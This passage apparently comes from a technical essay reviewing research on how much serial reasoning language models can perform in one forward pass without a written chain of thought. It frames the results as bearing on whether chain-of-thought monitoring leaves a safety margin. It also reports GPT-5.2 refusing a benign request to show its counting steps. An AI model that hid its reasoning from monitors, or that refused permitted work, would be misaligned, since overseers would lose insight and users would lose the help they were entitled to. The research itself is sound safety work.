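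Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, revised the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Their rule for which points count as interpretable is more specific. The model must produce text, code, images or similar output there, and the meaning of that output must derive from the model's initial training on human-understandable material. The rule is fairly permissive, since a chain of thought still counts if ordinary later training has made it hard to read. They also allow a single gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several operations can merge into one. Their bound for the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 is 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 for the same model.

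For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of d numbers each and a prompt of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. Take 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072. The depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling d adds only 240 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. It is therefore no surprise that the measure correlates strongly with the number of layers across open models. For ordinary transformers it adds little to a simple layer count, and its main use is for designs in which a "layer" is hard to define or in which the model loops through its layers or feeds its activations back in.

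Even some current open models are exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long normalisation procedure on just 16 numbers, adding 12,200 steps in total. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition, since a procedure with so few inputs and no learned parameters cannot carry out dangerous reasoning. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from a different form of attention, but they think this is less worrying than the same depth from additional layers.

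Model depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that in open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a pass, and they project that it will double every three to four years if training compute continues to increase fivefold a year. For closed models, they quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Ward and colleagues estimated that the length of question a frontier model can answer without a chain of thought, measured in minutes of human work, has doubled about once a year. These minutes are not equivalent to circuit steps, and a model can also answer longer questions because it knows more. Still, direct answers have improved much faster than depth has grown, which suggests that most models had not already been using all the depth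 they had.

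## How much information one pass can bring together

A lack of depth cannot explain every failure of a single pass. A circuit can decide whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros with a single majority gate, so the task is well inside TC0. Large models that answer immediately still fail on it when the string gets long. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to limited communication. Their theoretical model, the *bounded attention prefix oracle* (BAPO), leaves out depth and measures how much information must pass from the earlier part of a prompt to the later part.

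### A cut through the prompt

A prompt of n tokens can be split after token k into a *prefix* and a *suffix*. The model produces its answer at the last position, which is in the suffix, so any information it needs from the prefix has to cross the split. In a transformer, this can happen in two ways. Positions in the prefix can compute something in advance for later positions to use, but because the model reads from left to right, this computation cannot depend on the suffix. Positions in the suffix can also attend to particular tokens in the prefix, and the choice of tokens can depend on the suffix.

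A BAPO puts a limit on each route. It consists of three functions:

- The *prefix oracle* f sees only the prefix and sends on a summary of a bits.
- The *attention function* g sees the suffix and gives each prefix token a score, one token at a time. The b tokens with the highest scores cross the cut.
- The *suffix oracle* h sees the summary, the fetched tokens, the suffix and the value of k, and produces the answer.

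The BAPO solves a problem if

h(f(prefix), fetched tokens, suffix, k) = correct answer

for every input and every cut, whichever way ties between scores fall. The numbers a and b are its *prefix bandwidth* and *attention bandwidth*. All three functions can compute anything at all, so the only scarce resource is communication. Schnabel and colleagues call a problem *BAPO-easy* if some fixed a and b are enough at every input length, and *BAPO-hard* if the requirement grows with the input.

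Parity needs only a = 1 and b = 0, because f can output the parity of the prefix and h can update it with the rest. More generally, if a machine with a fixed number of states can solve a problem by reading the input once, f only has to output the machine's state after the prefix. Looking up the item at a given position takes one fetched token and no summary. To check whether two strings are equal, g selects a bit in the prefix that differs from its counterpart in the suffix, if there is one, and one summary bit records whether any two corresponding bits within the prefix differ.

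### Three prefixes and a one-bit summary

Majority looks much like parity, but its summary has to grow. Take strings of five bits, cut them after the second bit, and let f send a single bit, with no attention for now. The prefixes 00, 01 and 11 have to share two possible messages, so at least two of them produce the same one. This is the pigeonhole principle. Whichever two they are, some suffix leads to an error:

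| Prefixes with the same message | Suffix | Complete strings | More ones than zeros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 011 | 00011 and 01011 | No and yes |
| 01 and 11 | 001 | 01001 and 11001 | No and yes |
| 00 and 11 | 011 | 00011 and 11011 | No and yes |

In each row, h receives the same message and the same suffix twice, so it returns the same answer twice, and one of the two is wrong.

With 101 bits and a cut after bit 51, the prefix can hold anything from 0 to 51 ones. For any two of these 52 counts, some suffix produces a majority of ones with one count but not with the other. So f needs 52 different messages, which takes 6 bits. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the length, and log₂ n bits (rounded up) are always enough, because f can send the count.

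Schnabel and colleagues prove that a summary growing more slowly than log n fails even if g can use attention to fetch n^0.99 of the n tokens, including some of the bits that f leaves out. They pad all the competing prefixes with the same extra bits, as many zeros as ones, in the positions g will fetch from. For each possible suffix, they find the bit and position that would score highest and put that bit there in every prefix. The fetched tokens are then the same for every prefix, so they don't help distinguish the prefixes.

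### How long the chain has to be

A chain of thought gets around the limit by making each step small. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a BAPO with a 2-bit summary and three fetched tokens can solve any problem a computer can solve, if it is allowed to write enough tokens. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study how many tokens that takes for three hard problems: majority, *triplet matching* and *graph reachability*. Triplet matching means deciding whether any two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number. Graph reachability means deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one node to another.

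Their proof extends the pigeonhole argument to the whole chain. Because g can fetch only b tokens at each step, a short chain leaves most of the prefix unread, which leaves room to put padding at every position g reads. Two inputs with opposite answers then produce the same chain, token by token, and the same final answer. The argument fails only when the chain is long enough to use up the padding, which can fill a fixed share of the input.

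| Problem | The chain must grow at least in proportion to | Length of a known chain, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, n bits | n | n log n |
| Triplet matching, n numbers | n | n |
| Reachability, n nodes and m links | m | n² |
| Pointer chasing, κ hops in a list of n | No bound proved | κ |

The known chains carry out ordinary algorithms. For majority, the chain updates a running count after each bit. The factor of log n appears only because the proof represents the count in binary. For triplet matching, the chain takes each number in turn, writes down the partner that would complete a match, and checks whether the list contains it. For reachability, it runs a graph search and writes out the status of every node at each step.

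Finding such chains required changing the definition. Under the original definition, a BAPO could write out the input a second time, so that every cut left a complete copy on one side. Because both oracles have unlimited power, it could then solve any yes/no problem in one step, even one that no computer can solve. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore require that a BAPO with the same bandwidths also be able to compute the summary f.

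Pointer chasing generalizes the earlier four-arrow puzzle to κ hops through a list in which each entry gives the position of another. A chain that writes one position per hop needs κ tokens however long the list is, so a problem can be BAPO-hard and still have a short chain. The difficulty in one step also has a different cause, which is the limited number of rounds of attention. Tomlinson and colleagues consider a BAPO with ℓ rounds, in which each round can use what the previous one fetched. If each round may fetch one token, four rounds are enough for four hops but not for eleven on long enough lists. The result is therefore about depth as much as communication.

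### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on lists of up to 101 items

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the three hard problems at sizes 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" instances at each size, so guessing scores 50%. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose reasoning can be switched off or set to low, medium or high effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose minimum reasoning budget is 128 tokens. They left out Anthropic's Claude models, for which they could neither switch reasoning off nor see how many reasoning tokens were used.

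With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell quickly to chance on all three problems as they grew larger. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every effort level, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in proportion to problem size. Gemini also fell to chance at its minimum reasoning budget. With an unrestricted budget it did much better, but its accuracy on the majority problem still dropped to about 75% at the larger sizes, even though it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on 101 bits, far more than a running count requires. Having enough tokens therefore does not guarantee that a model uses them well.

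Three BAPO-easy problems served as controls: finding the largest number in a list, finding the rightmost even number, and checking whether two bit strings are equal. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 was near perfect on the largest number and on equality. With reasoning, its token use on these two levelled off as the inputs grew. Token use kept rising for the rightmost even number, though it stayed far below the level of the hard problems, and Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that the model tracks positions poorly. The largest number and equality also depend on every item in the prompt, so long input alone does not explain the model's failures on the hard problems. However, finding a maximum may also be much more common in training data than comparing counts that differ by one, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of bandwidth.

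The majority strings were as evenly split as possible, with 51 ones out of 101 for "yes" and 50 for "no". This makes accuracy a poor measure of how much information was transmitted. Suppose a model estimates the number of ones with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five. It would do quite well on most strings of 101 random bits, but it would be right only about 54% of the time on these strings.

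Schnabel and colleagues had found the same division in older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in more natural material. The models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review among positive ones, which is a lookup, than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. They also found it hard to track a value through a series of assignments in a computer program, which is a form of reachability.

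### Word limits and refusals to count

To control the length of the chain of thought, Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and had it write out its reasoning in the answer. Some prompts asked for exactly 50, 100 or 200 words, some asked for step-by-step thinking without a limit, and some spelled out an algorithm. On triplet matching and reachability, the unlimited prompts kept accuracy high, and token use again grew roughly in proportion to input size. The 50- and 100-word prompts recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while the 200-word prompts brought accuracy close to perfect even at size 101.

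On the majority task, by contrast, GPT-5.2 often skipped the count and stated a total, which could be wrong, and sometimes it declined outright. One answer began, "I can't provide the requested step-by-step chain-of-thought counting". Tomlinson and colleagues presume that OpenAI trained or prompted the model not to disclose its reasoning. In another answer it kept a correct tally through all 25 bits, so it could count. The poor majority scores in this part of the experiment are a measurement fault, not evidence for or against the bound.

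Tomlinson and colleagues interpret the shortfall at 50 and 100 words as a sign that the problems require more tokens than these limits allow, but the theorems aren't precise enough to support that reading. With its constants included, the majority proof rules out only chains shorter than about n/(2^(2a+2)·b) tokens. For a = b = 1 and 101 bits, that is six tokens, and a larger bandwidth lowers it further.

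The bounds also apply to the worst case, and the test lists were easier. The "yes" lists for triplet matching consisted mostly of random numbers, so at size 101 any given number had a partner about 39% of the time. A model that checked only ten numbers would find a match in about 99% of these lists and would never be wrong on the "no" lists. A model with a fixed-length chain could therefore score very well at every size. In the reachability graphs, random extra links often created shortcuts, and in one published example the start node linked directly to the target. The results fit the prediction that harder problems need longer chains, but they don't measure the minimum length needed.

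### Majority against the A5 product

A depth limit and a communication limit would have different effects on majority and on the A5 word problem, which is to compute the product of a long list of rearrangements. Majority needs little depth, so a depth limit cannot explain why GPT-5.2 falls to chance on it.

Neither BAPO paper discusses A5, but the other half of the comparison can be inferred directly from the definitions. Let f send the product of all the moves in the prefix, which takes 6 bits because there are 60 possible products. Then h multiplies that product by the moves in the suffix and outputs the result. This works at every cut and for lists of any length, with a = 6 and b = 0, so the problem is BAPO-easy. It remains easy under the stricter definition, because one can compute the product of a longer prefix from the product of a shorter one and the moves in between. If accuracy on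 A5 falls as the list grows from ten moves to a thousand, a limit on the information that crosses a cut cannot be the cause, because 6 bits are still enough.

"Easy" here describes only how the number of bits grows with list length. At 101 items, majority and A5 both need 6 bits at their worst cut. A model that fails on majority at this length because it cannot pass 6 bits across the cut should also fail on A5. It should fail there even on short lists, once all 60 products are about equally likely, and lengthening the list further should make no difference. If depth were the limit instead, the model would get majority right at every length but lose accuracy on A5 as the list grows. Running both tasks on one released model with reasoning off would take little compute, and either result would be informative.

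There is already some evidence on A5, where the small transformers of He and colleagues handled longer lists when they had more layers. A bandwidth limit does not predict this, because the same number of bits must cross the cut at every length. Together with the majority results, this makes it unlikely that all failures of direct answering have a single cause.

### What a BAPO leaves out

A BAPO is more powerful than a transformer in some respects. Its oracles can multiply a thousand rearrangements in one step, so A5 is not hard for it. It also has access to the exact position of every token.

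In other respects a BAPO is weaker than a real transformer. A transformer's attention can average over the whole prompt, and the average of 101 bits shows which value is in the majority, whereas a BAPO can only fetch b separate tokens. A transformer can also look back at results computed at earlier positions and choose among them based on the question. A BAPO fetches its tokens straight from the input, and its summary cannot depend on the question. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that the unlimited power of h makes up for it.

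That seems doubtful for reachability. The graphs in the proof consist of separate paths, with the links listed in order from the start nodes onward. In principle, each position could copy the name of the start node from the link before it, layer by layer, and the last position could then answer by fetching the name from one position. This would take many layers for a long path, so depth could be the real obstacle even though the problem is BAPO-hard.

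The small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues learned majority, which is BAPO-hard, but not parity, which needs only one bit of communication. This is the reverse of the predicted order. Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, analyse a different idealisation, in which each attention head reads exactly one position. In their model too, the chain of thought for reachability has to grow at least in proportion to the number of links. But parity also needs a chain that grows with the input, so the two theories agree on reachability and disagree on parity.

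So the limit in large models, if there is one, does not come from the architecture. Each position in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, carries 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, which should be enough to hold a 6-bit count. Schnabel and colleagues therefore write of *effective* bandwidth, and they say they don't know what causes the limit. They suggest that narrow communication may even help a model generalise in ordinary text. If training produces the limit in this way, it would be hard to distinguish from a discovery limit, and better training might remove it.

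Counting may also fail when a model has to report a count it already has. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked open models how many times an animal appears in a passage. A simple linear formula could recover the count from their activations almost perfectly, yet Qwen3-8B picked the correct digit from nine options only 13.7% of the time. Garcia concludes that the model has the count but cannot turn it into the right word. However, the formula read the average of the activations at every mention of the animal, so Garcia's procedure had already gathered the information from across the passage, which is the step that a communication limit would block.

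A second experiment is better evidence for Garcia's view. He retrained only the part of the output stage that scores the nine digits, and accuracy on the nine-way choice rose to 60.7%. The output stage reads only the last position, so a good deal of information about the count must have reached that position. But the retrained model never produced a correct count when it could write freely. A small adjustment to the attention layers gave 83.1% correct in free writing, which suggests that moving the information to the last position was part of the problem after all.

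*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise attributes errors on a simple counting task to faulty routing inside the model. According to *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), the fault there is a late layer that overwrites an already correct count. A model with that fault would fail on majority just as BAPO theory predicts, even if it had enough bandwidth.

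## Models trained on tasks with a known number of steps

When a released model fails at counting or following links, outsiders can't check whether its training gave it a fair chance to learn the task. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own models on artificial tasks, where they choose the number of steps, the number of layers and the kind of feedback. Xu and colleagues did this with paths through a graph, and He and colleagues did it with products of permutations. Deeper models handled longer permutation problems, but even quadrupling the number of layers made no difference on the graph problems. Differences in the feedback the models got during training probably explain much of this disagreement.

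### Products of up to 128 moves

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the word problems of four groups. A word problem asks for the product of a list of moves, and each move was one token. The groups were A5, S5, the rotations of a dial with 60 positions, and A4×Z5, which also has 60 elements.

Some of the models learned to write down the running product after every move. With four layers, these models got every A5 answer right at all lengths from 8 to 128.

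Other models had to answer in a single pass. Feedback on the final product alone would give such a model very little to learn from, so He and colleagues used *dense supervision*. A transformer already makes a prediction at every position of its input, and they trained each prediction to match the running product up to that point. The model never receives these predictions as input, so they add feedback during training but no depth.

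On A5, accuracy still collapsed once the lists were long enough. This happened at 16 moves with two layers and at 64 with four, while models with eight layers still got 88.6% right at 64 moves. He and colleagues also measured the *tracked prefix* of the product, which is the longest opening stretch of a list in which accuracy is at least 90% at every position. It was about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. With two and four layers it stayed the same on longer lists, as one would expect from a depth limit. On a list of 128 moves, for example, a four-layer model is accurate for only about the first 30.

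The models seem to combine some moves in parallel, because doubling the layers nearly quadrupled the tracked prefix both times. If each layer could add only a fixed number of moves, the prefix would have doubled. If every layer instead doubled the prefix, going from four layers to eight would multiply it by 16, to about 480 moves. But the longest lists in this comparison had only 128 moves, which left little room to test whether the eight-layer models could track more than 110. He and colleagues also trained on lists of 256 moves, but within their fixed number of training steps, accuracy fell even on the dial, which needs only counting.

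The 11.4% error rate at 64 moves is also a sign of incomplete training. These models read from left to right, so the product of the first 64 moves is the same problem whether the list ends there or goes on. A network with enough layers to follow 110 moves also has enough for 64, so the errors are unlikely to come from a lack of depth.

### A quarter of the answers on A4×Z5

The other groups show what a model learns to do in one forward pass when, in theory, it can do better than guess. The table gives the results for four-layer models with dense supervision.

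| Group | Chance level | Ceiling for long lists | Accuracy in one pass at 128 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 | About 1 |
| A4×Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | About 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | About 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | About 1/60 |

A4×Z5 is the exception, because the models got only a quarter of the answers right even though its ceiling is 100%. Each element of this group combines one of the 12 even rearrangements of four things (A4) with a position on a five-position dial (Z5). Counting is enough to find the dial position. The 12 rearrangements fall into three classes of four, and counting is also enough to find the class of a product. This narrows the 60 possible answers to four, and a guess among four is right 25% of the time.

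The models evidently did this. In six further runs at 64 and 128 moves, He and colleagues found that the models identified the right group of four candidates at least 99.9% of the time but picked the right element only 24.9% to 25.1% of the time.

A shallow circuit can compute the rest. The remaining information within a class consists of two parities, and each move's contribution to them depends on the class of the product before it. The circuit has already computed all those classes in its first round of counting, so it can adjust every contribution at the same time and then count again. Two rounds of counting therefore solve the problem at any length.

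He and colleagues conclude that models don't learn this circuit in training. Four layers are probably enough for two rounds of counting, although a ceiling of 100% guarantees only that some fixed depth is enough. The models had learned the first round, and in a separate parity experiment with four layers, 15 of 18 runs with dense supervision reached at least 99.7%. The same kind of network therefore learned each part separately but never combined them.

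On S5, luck determined whether a model learned the shortcut of working out if the product is odd or even. Five of eight runs learned it at 64 moves, and all eight at 128. The runs at each length differed only in their random seed, so a depth limit should have affected all of them equally.

Feedback mattered even more. When He and colleagues trained on the final product alone, the models learned nothing on any of the four groups, and average accuracy stayed within 0.12 percentage points of chance at every length. That includes eight moves on the dial, which models with dense supervision solve. On S5, training for 120,000 steps instead of the usual 6,000 to 10,000 didn't help the models find the odd-or-even shortcut, and neither did practising on that shortcut first. He and colleagues set these runs aside because a model that learns nothing can't be used to test a ceiling. But the runs are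 good evidence of a discovery limit, since somebody who had trained only on final answers might have wrongly concluded that a transformer can't add eight numbers in one pass.

### Chains with gaps

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every k-th running product. With k = 4, for instance, each written step must account for four new moves. The models solved the task when they wrote every product but stayed at chance when they skipped any, even at k = 2.

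He and colleagues take this to show that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input. But the model failed with a chain that contained every second product, and that chain's length also grows with the input. Each pass had to multiply only two new moves into the running product. Since the same architecture could follow about 30 moves in a single pass when it had dense supervision, a lack of depth can't explain the failure.

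A more plausible explanation is that the single-move step is easy to memorise. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of a running product and a move. With two moves there are 216,000, and the model would have to memorise them all unless it learns to do one multiplication and then the other. It gets no feedback on the intermediate product to help it learn this.

Training a model with a chain also seems to leave it unable to solve the problem without one. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of their fully trained models with filler, accuracy fell to chance on every group, even the dial, which models trained to answer directly had solved in a single pass. The drop on A5 was unavoidable for long lists if the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 is right, but the drop on the dial came only from how the models were trained.

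### Star graphs

Xu and colleagues used a task with no such head start, in which the model gets feedback on its final answer and nothing else. A *star graph* has a centre and several branches of equal length. Here is one with three branches, given as a shuffled list of links between numbered points:

1–5, 7–3, 9–4, 7–2, 6–0, 5–7, 8–1, 2–9, 3–6

The model has to find the path from the centre, 7, to the end of one branch, 8, and name the first point after 7. The easiest method is to work backwards. Point 8 links to 1, 1 links to 5, and 5 links to 7, so the answer is 5. Xu and colleagues count this as three planning steps, one for each link between the centre and the target. Working backwards takes only two lookups to reach the answer, and in general a graph with m steps takes m − 1. Xu and colleagues leave out two-step graphs because a single lookup solves them.

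Obvious shortcuts don't work because the points next to the centre, 2, 3 and 5, each start a branch of the same length, and the numbering and the order of the links are random. Only the target at its far end distinguishes the right branch, so a model that can't connect the two ends of that branch has to guess, and with k branches it will be right 1/k of the time. No single link gives the answer away, whereas one sentence did in Jiang and Zhai's test.

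This design also makes the task hard to learn. Suppose a model traces the path from 8 back to 1 but gets no further. That doesn't help it choose among 2, 3 and 5, so its accuracy doesn't improve and training doesn't reward the progress.

### The test for planning capacity

Xu and colleagues correct accuracy for guessing with the formula used earlier and call the result *skill*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. They test each model on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model has *latent planning capacity* at a given number of steps if its skill is detectably above zero for at least one of these branch counts. Skill is detectably above zero if the probability of doing as well by guessing is at most 1 in 100,000.

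A model can pass while getting most of the answers wrong. On graphs with ten branches and 100 test questions, it needs only 26 correct answers, a skill of 0.178. A limit of seven steps in this paper therefore means that the model did better than guessing at seven steps, though it may have been far from reliable.

The test can also miss a real ability, because 100 questions is a small sample for such a strict threshold. Without solved examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 had skill scores between 0.10 and 0.23 on six-step graphs. On the graphs with ten branches, it got 25 answers right, one short of passing. Across all five kinds of graph, it got 207 of 500 answers right, where guessing would give about 138. Luck is very unlikely to explain that difference, but under the paper's rule GPT-5.4 still counts as unable to plan six steps without examples. A one-step difference between models is therefore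 weak evidence that their abilities differ.

### Three to seven steps in one pass

Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned several released models. Each training run used graphs with a fixed number of steps and a fixed number of branches, so no model could learn from easier cases first.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Most steps learned | Branch numbers on which it failed at that length |
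|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 | None |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 | None |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2,000 | 5 | 2, 3 and 10 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 4 |

When a model succeeded, its skill was nearly always above 0.95. Every model's skill fell to zero or near zero one step beyond its limit, on all five kinds of graph. GPT-4o, for example, had a skill of at least 0.96 on four of the five kinds of five-step graph, but between −0.11 and 0.08 on six-step graphs. Its limit was only two steps higher than that of a far smaller model with 1.6 million parameters, although the larger models did much better on graphs with ten branches.

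OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues put three solved examples in its prompt and switched its reasoning off. Its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, and it was still detectably above chance at seven but not at eight. In the models where they tried both methods, fine-tuning reached at least as many steps as examples in the prompt, so they treat seven steps as a lower bound for what fine-tuning could achieve with GPT-5.4. They did not run the model with reasoning on, so the paper reports no reasoning gain for it.

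These failures don't seem to come from a shortage of layers. The small transformer failed at four steps with eight layers, and also with 16 and 32. Adding attention heads or widening the layers didn't help either. The gaps in the table are further evidence. Qwen 3 32B learned five-step graphs with four or five branches, but not with two. A two-branch graph is smaller and has the same number of steps, so a model with enough layers for four branches has enough for two.

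The course of training fits a discovery limit much better. The models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which made them as accurate as guessing. After that, accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed where it was. In its failed runs, the small transformer went on to memorise its training graphs, which didn't help it on new ones. It failed differently with ten branches, where it never even learned to name a neighbour.

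Xu and colleagues examined the small transformer's attention. In the successful runs with four or five branches, earlier layers attended mostly to the target and later layers to points progressively closer to the centre, so the model seems to have learned to work backwards. In the failed runs, the model spread its attention almost evenly over all branches.

A weakness of these experiments is that GPT-4o was trained on only 100 graphs per run, because of the cost. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its limit, but they doubt it, because the failures were abrupt and more data did not remove the limit in the open models.

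### Failing at six steps and succeeding at eight

The best evidence against a depth limit comes from Xu and colleagues, who took the version of each model that had learned the hardest graphs it could and tested it on longer ones without further training. Qwen 3 32B had learned five steps and was still above chance at eight. The abstract gives eight steps as the furthest any model got, but the detailed results put GPT-4o above chance at nine.

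Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet the same architecture solved many six-step problems after training on five steps, so it must have enough layers for six. The models trained on six steps therefore failed to discover a strategy that their architecture could execute. Training on five-step graphs occasionally finds this strategy, which then also works on somewhat longer graphs.

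Performance also declined as the graphs got longer, so execution has limits too. In many of the errors, including 95% of those by Qwen 2.5 7B, the model chose a point on the correct branch but too far out. In the example above, this would mean answering 1 instead of 5. Xu and colleagues see a second ceiling here, on how many steps a model can carry out internally.

The error could also come from training. Qwen 2.5 7B was trained only on three-step graphs, where the answer is always two links back from the target. If it goes back two links on a four-step graph, it ends up on the right branch, one point short of the answer. It would make this mistake even with plenty of layers left.

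### Twenty steps in writing

As a control, Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards from the target and end with the answer. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates, and their average skill was at least 0.99 on graphs with twenty steps. The small transformer averaged 0.78 at twenty steps because it failed completely on graphs with ten branches but solved the rest.

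This rules out the idea that the task is simply beyond these models. Xu and colleagues go further and say that the bottleneck is discovery, but the control on its own can't establish that, because it changes two things at once. Writing out the path gives the model a new pass for every step, which would overcome a depth limit. It also gives the model feedback on every step, which would overcome a discovery limit. (The prompt for the large models even explained that they could find the answer by working backwards.)

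Separating the effects of the feedback and the extra passes would take a model that gets only one of them. Xu and colleagues have one result for feedback alone. They gradually removed the written steps during training, and the small eight-layer transformer learned to solve six-step graphs with two branches in a single pass. It used no more depth for its final answers than the model that had failed at four steps.

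### Training on a mixture of lengths

Saparov and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that small transformers can search much further ahead in one pass. They trained a six-layer model to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal, in a graph of up to 41 points with one-way links. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of links the model has to follow before it can tell the right direction from the wrong ones. The training data contained lookaheads from 1 to 20 in equal proportion, and the model became nearly perfect over this range. Xu and colleagues summarise the result as near-perfect planning for at least 15 steps in one forward pass.

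Xu and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. Easy and hard graphs were mixed together from the start of training, but a model can learn one-link cases first and then extend the same method to two links and then three, and training rewards each stage. The mixture made a large difference in Saparov and colleagues' own experiments. When they generated graphs with a more obvious random method, nearly all the graphs had a lookahead of one or two, and the resulting model did poorly even at a lookahead of five.

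Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the successful model searches. For each point in the graph, it keeps a set of the points that can be reached from there, and each layer merges these sets. This is pointer doubling applied to whole sets, so the reach can double with every layer, and six layers can cover far more than 20 links. They switched off individual attention connections, traced the effects, and found this method in almost all the examples they analysed.

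A model can fail on longer lookaheads even when it has enough layers to handle them. When the training data contained lookaheads only up to 12, the model managed 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. Saparov and colleagues explain that training did not require it to merge the largest sets available, since smaller ones were enough for its training graphs. This supports the view that the errors of Qwen 2.5 7B came from what it learned in training rather than from a shortage of layers.

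The comparison with star graphs is imperfect. Saparov and colleagues trained on 883 million freshly generated examples, while the small transformer of Xu and colleagues saw the same 100,000 graphs repeatedly, which allowed it to memorise them. The six-layer model could also attend to the input in both directions, whereas ordinary language models attend only to earlier tokens. The mixture of lengths is the most natural explanation for the difference between 3 steps and 20, but the amount of data may have contributed substantially.

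In theory, too, the layers were sufficient. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct transformers that search a graph and choose each move by looking ahead. With k layers (k at least 3), their construction looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, so 8 layers are enough for 33 steps and 16 layers for 8,193. The weights are chosen by hand in a sufficiently wide network, and the paper's proof about learning covers only two-layer models that train on written searches. The result therefore shows what the layers make possible, but not whether ordinary training would achieve it.

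Mixing in easy cases helps only up to a point. Saparov and colleagues gave eight-layer models a fixed amount of training and found that the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size increased. Larger models did no better. They also let the model write out its search step by step, which required only a few layers, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Writing out steps evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will overcome a discovery limit.

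### Where extra layers helped

The case for a discovery limit on star graphs is therefore strong. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current models fundamentally need to write out complex plans, and that this provides a safety margin for monitoring the chain of thought. I put less weight on that margin than they do, because it depends on how developers train their models. A developer might eliminate much of it without changing the architecture, by training on a mixture of lengths or gradually removing the written steps.

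The growth with layers on A5 is the main evidence for a depth limit in these experiments. It is also consistent with the results on star graphs, given how the models were trained. Dense supervision on a list of 128 moves includes feedback on the product of the first two moves, the first three, and so on, so every training example in effect contains all the shorter problems, much like the mixture of lookaheads that Saparov and colleagues used. A model can start with the short problems and extend its method to longer ones until it runs out of layers. Without the short problems, it stops improving long before it reaches that limit, and adding layers doesn't help because it wasn't using the ones it had.

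With four layers and the same kind of feedback, the models handled 128 moves on the dial but only about 30 on A5. Long inputs and a lack of training signal can't explain that difference, and the theory predicts that A5 needs more depth as the lists grow.

The number 30 is less certain. Dense supervision missed a circuit on A4×Z5, and it may have missed a better one for A5. An eight-layer model also has about four times as many parameters in its layers as a two-layer one, and He and colleagues trained both for the same number of steps, so some of the growth could come from easier learning. The tracked prefix is best taken as a lower bound on what each depth allows. A good further test would be to train star-graph models with 4, 8 and 16 layers on mixed lengths. If depth limits the models once they have found the method, their reach should then grow with the number of layers, as it did on A5.

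## Questions that combine several facts without written steps

Most questions people ask a released model concern facts it learned from text, and many require more than one fact. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" without writing anything first, a model has to identify John Lennon from the song and then Yoko Ono from Lennon, all in one forward pass. Models fail on many such questions even when they can answer each half separately, although two lookups should fit easily into a model with dozens of layers.

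### The compositionality gap

Researchers call the middle link, here Lennon, the *bridge entity*. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure of the failure, the *compositionality gap*. It counts only questions for which the model knows every fact involved, meaning that it answers each single-hop part correctly:

gap = (all parts right, whole question wrong) / (all parts right)

The restriction excludes errors that come from ignorance. Press and colleagues found that the gap did not vanish as models grew.

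We can calculate the gap for two small open models from counts in *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper used MQuAKE, a collection of questions with up to four hops.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 298 of 531 (56%) | 366 of 499 (73%) | 178 of 220 (81%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 420 of 1,029 (41%) | 477 of 807 (59%) | 397 of 672 (59%) |

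For Llama 3 8B, the gap was the same at four hops as at three, which is odd if every extra hop requires more layers. The comparison is rough, though, because the longer questions also cover different topics.

The gap can also understate how hard it is for models to combine facts. Many texts mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model may connect the two directly without identifying Lennon. A correct answer reached this way is not evidence that the model can follow two links.

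### Finding Lennon too late

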